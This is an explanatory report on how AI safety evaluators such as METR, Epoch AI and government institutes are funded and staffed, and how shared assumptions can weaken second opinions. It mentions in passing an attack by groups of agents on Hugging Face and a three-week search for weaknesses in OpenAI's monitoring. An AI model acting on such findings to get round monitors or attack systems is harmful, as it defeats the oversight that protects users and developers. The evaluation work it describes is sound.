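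Under an ordinary contract, the evaluator would have to persuade a developer to pay for a test that might delay the developer's product. A developer worried about its internal agents might agree, but it could also have its own staff do the work privately. If no developer will pay, the evaluator has to use its profits. With a 10% profit margin, it would need $10 million in other contracts to fund this one test.

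In a regulatory market, an investor might fund a new test, betting that the government will soon require it. If the test costs $1 million to develop and the investor puts the chance of a requirement at one in four, they would want at least $4 million in extra profit if it happens. Investors can make this bet more easily if officials announce which dangers they expect to cover next, even before anyone knows how to test for them.

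An evaluator funded by philanthropy has to convince one donor that the danger is real, but doesn't need a customer or a forecast of regulation. A million dollars is about 1.4% of the commitments METR raised during six months of 2026, so an established group could start at once with money it already has. A new group without a reputation might spend most of the six months looking for a donor. A donor can also lose interest just when the test needs replacing.

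A government institute could assign its own staff or give the evaluator a grant. The institute has less need to show a profit or please a donor, but its managers have to weigh the proposal against dangers that ministers already know about. Testing for attacks by groups of agents might have seemed a strange priority before the summer of 2026, and by the time it was easy to fund, it would have been too late to give warning.

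With a **pooled fund**, the evaluator would apply to the shared-methods account. Charging six developers 0.1% of their revenue would raise $30 million a year if each had annual revenue of $5 billion. If a tenth of that went to shared methods, the account could pay for three tests of this size. The fund would be slow. A four-month grant round followed by six months of building would take ten months. If the length of task that models can complete doubled every four months, it would grow almost sixfold in that time. The fund would do better to give trusted evaluators a yearly allowance and ask them afterwards how they spent it.

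Kalkar and colleagues would also make the grants conditional on everyone having equal access to the results, but the test's items have to stay secret. The evaluator could publish the method and the software and share the items only with other qualified evaluators.

**Insurance.** Suppose a $1 million test led to repairs that cut the yearly chance of a $1 trillion disaster by a tenth. The public would avoid $500 million a year in expected harm, but the insurer would save only $500,000 a year. Rival insurers could also use the published result without paying for it. Insurers would probably have to fund such tests jointly, as car insurers do through the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety.

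In this example, the pooled fund looks best if it can move quickly, because it has steady income and doesn't depend on a developer wanting the test. But no such fund exists yet, and creating one would require a law. Until then, evaluators with an unpopular idea for a test will depend mostly on donors and governments.

### What donors have paid for

Philanthropy has already funded methods that other evaluators can use. In October 2024, RAND (2024) announced about $38 million for itself and METR from The Audacious Project, a funding initiative at TED. The money was for developing tests, running them before each new generation of models came out, and sharing the tools so that newer organisations could start more easily. METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) lists the Gates Foundation and the Skoll Foundation, which are not mainly AI funders, among the initiative's backers.

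METR's *Progress Report* (2026) gives an idea of what donations paid for between March and June 2026. METR assessed four developers' internal models, published research on its own methods, and released Hawk, a platform for running large numbers of tests in the cloud. At least one government unit planned to use it. A developer buying a report on its own model would have had little reason to pay for Hawk.

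Epoch AI, which builds FrontierMath, has also grown through grants. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists $22.7 million in general support from the grant-maker Coefficient Giving in October 2026, after $8.5 million in April 2025. General support lets Epoch AI decide what to build, but receiving so much from one donor makes a test builder vulnerable if that donor's priorities change, much as an evaluator with two customers is vulnerable to losing one.

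Private investors have begun to fund evaluators too. CNBC reported that Vals AI, a for-profit company, grew from eight employees to about 30 in 2026 and announced a $40 million funding round in August. This supports Hadfield and Clark's prediction that investors will back testing companies. But Vals AI tests how well models do the work of particular industries, which businesses want to know before they buy. Its funding is weaker evidence that investors will pay for tests of dangers that customers don't ask about.

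### How much the evaluators can do now

METR has much more money than it had two years ago. METR's *Updates* reported in August 2026 that the organization had raised around $71 million in commitments in six months. CNBC compared this with total contributions of $13.6 million in 2024. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because donors may pay out a commitment over several years. At an assumed $600,000 a year per employee, including overheads, $71 million would still fund 50 employees for more than two years.

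METR has fewer than 50 people, though it has grown since April, when The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* described it as a 30-person nonprofit. Its founder, Beth Barnes, told Business Insider that the difficulty was finding talent rather than money, according to Business Standard. METR was advertising salaries of up to $503,000 at the time. Barnes had said earlier, in an appeal for donations posted on the Effective Altruism Forum as elizabethbarnes, that fundraising limited recruiting to some degree because pay at AI companies was rising so fast. More money helps METR compete for people who can do the work, but it doesn't increase their number.

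Developers' new openness adds to the strain on evaluators' staff. METR's *Updates* page has six entries dated between 22 September and 5 November 2026, and four of them each assess a single company's model, risk report or monitoring system. For one of the four, a METR employee and a Redwood Research employee spent three weeks looking for weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring. These assessments may all be worth doing, but the same researchers could be building longer tasks, and that work is easier to postpone because it has no developer's deadline.

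Apollo Research's assessment at OpenAI takes six people four months, or 24 person-months, the same as the four-person, six-month test in the example above. Unless it leads to a better test, this assessment at one company will have used as much labour as building a new test.

METR names AISI, the British institute, among its donors, so AISI funds other groups' work as well as its own. This lets AISI support a test without hiring the people who build it, which may matter more than the size of the grant when specialists are so scarce. It also means that METR isn't financially independent of AISI, so a second opinion from METR on one of AISI's tests would deserve a note about the funding.

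CAISI, the American institute, may also get the job of licensing verifiers for frontier models. A draft bill from June 2026, described by Kalkar and colleagues, would have made it the main licensor. The FRONTIER Act, introduced a month later, gives the licensing to the Department of Commerce, which includes CAISI. If CAISI's testers have to review licence applications without extra staff, they will have less time for tests. They would also have to police companies that could offer them much higher salaries.

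Computing costs less than staff for many tests, but the cost grows as tasks get longer. ARC Prize's six published runs of GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, with different harnesses and effort settings, cost about $176,000 in total. Coefficient Giving gave Epoch AI $600,000 for computing in July 2026, which would pay for testing about three models at that rate.

Developers give METR free computing, which spares it much of this expense. METR says it has never accepted money from AI companies, and it refuses donations made by employees of frontier developers or at their direction. But if a developer withdrew the free computing, METR would have to raise money to replace it or run fewer tests. A pooled fund could remove this dependence by paying the ordinary price for computing.

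### People who move between developers and evaluators

Evaluators recruit from a small group of people, many of whom have worked for developers or could easily do so. Barnes worked at OpenAI and DeepMind before she founded METR. Paul Christiano also worked at OpenAI, then founded the Alignment Research Center, the nonprofit where METR began. By 2024 he was head of AI safety at CAISI's predecessor, a government institute.

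Hiring people from developers makes evaluators better at their work. Someone who has trained a frontier model knows where a test is likely to break and which explanations from a developer are implausible. Hadfield and Clark list as an advantage of regulatory markets that engineers would bring such knowledge from the companies to their regulators. Barnes has argued that METR needs staff who might otherwise work at the developers, because judging a company's safety case now depends on details of how it trained the model.

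Hiring evaluators from the companies they evaluate also creates the overlapping professional networks that Hadfield and Clark list among the ways an industry can capture its regulator. Even without a bribe, an evaluator may simply trust an old colleague's account, or regard a risk as acceptable because everyone she worked with did. Rules against owning shares don't address this, because an evaluator with no shares can still think like the people she is evaluating.

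### When evaluators share the developers' assumptions

The worry also applies to the choice of which dangers to test. METR's stated mission is to help the world avoid catastrophic mistakes with AI, particularly the loss of human control over it, and safety researchers at the developers often share that concern. METR shares a building in Berkeley with other AI safety groups, according to The Indian Express. People who read the same papers and know one another may agree on which dangers matter before anyone writes a test.

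Kalkar and colleagues call the result ideological capture. They think IVO proposals concentrate too much on catastrophic risks from a few developers' models and too little on how schools, employers and other organisations use AI. They want lawmakers to decide which risks need outside evaluation, so that evaluators can't just test for the ones that interest them most. That would make the choice accountable, but lawmakers can also overlook dangers, and they usually learn about new ones from the same experts.

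A concern that developers and evaluators share may be correct, and the attack on Hugging Face was close to what METR had been worried about. The overlap between developers and evaluators does less harm when evaluators choose that subject than when they decide how to test it, since METR's time-horizon tasks still left out groups of agents.

Shared assumptions also reduce the value of a second opinion. If two evaluators each miss 20% of dangerous abilities and their mistakes are independent, only 4% of those abilities will get past both. If half of each evaluator's misses instead come from a blind spot they share, about 11% will get past both, and adding a third evaluator with the same blind spot lowers that only to about 10%. An evaluator without the blind spot would help much more, even if less skilled overall.

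Funders can therefore support newcomers as well as pay for more staff at the groups they already know. The new-entrant grants in Kalkar and colleagues' fund could go to virologists, bank fraud investigators or people who run power stations, without requiring experience at an AI company. These newcomers would need help from experienced evaluators with harnesses and elicitation, and some of their tests would fail. But they might look for dangers that METR, Apollo and the developers have all learned to ignore.
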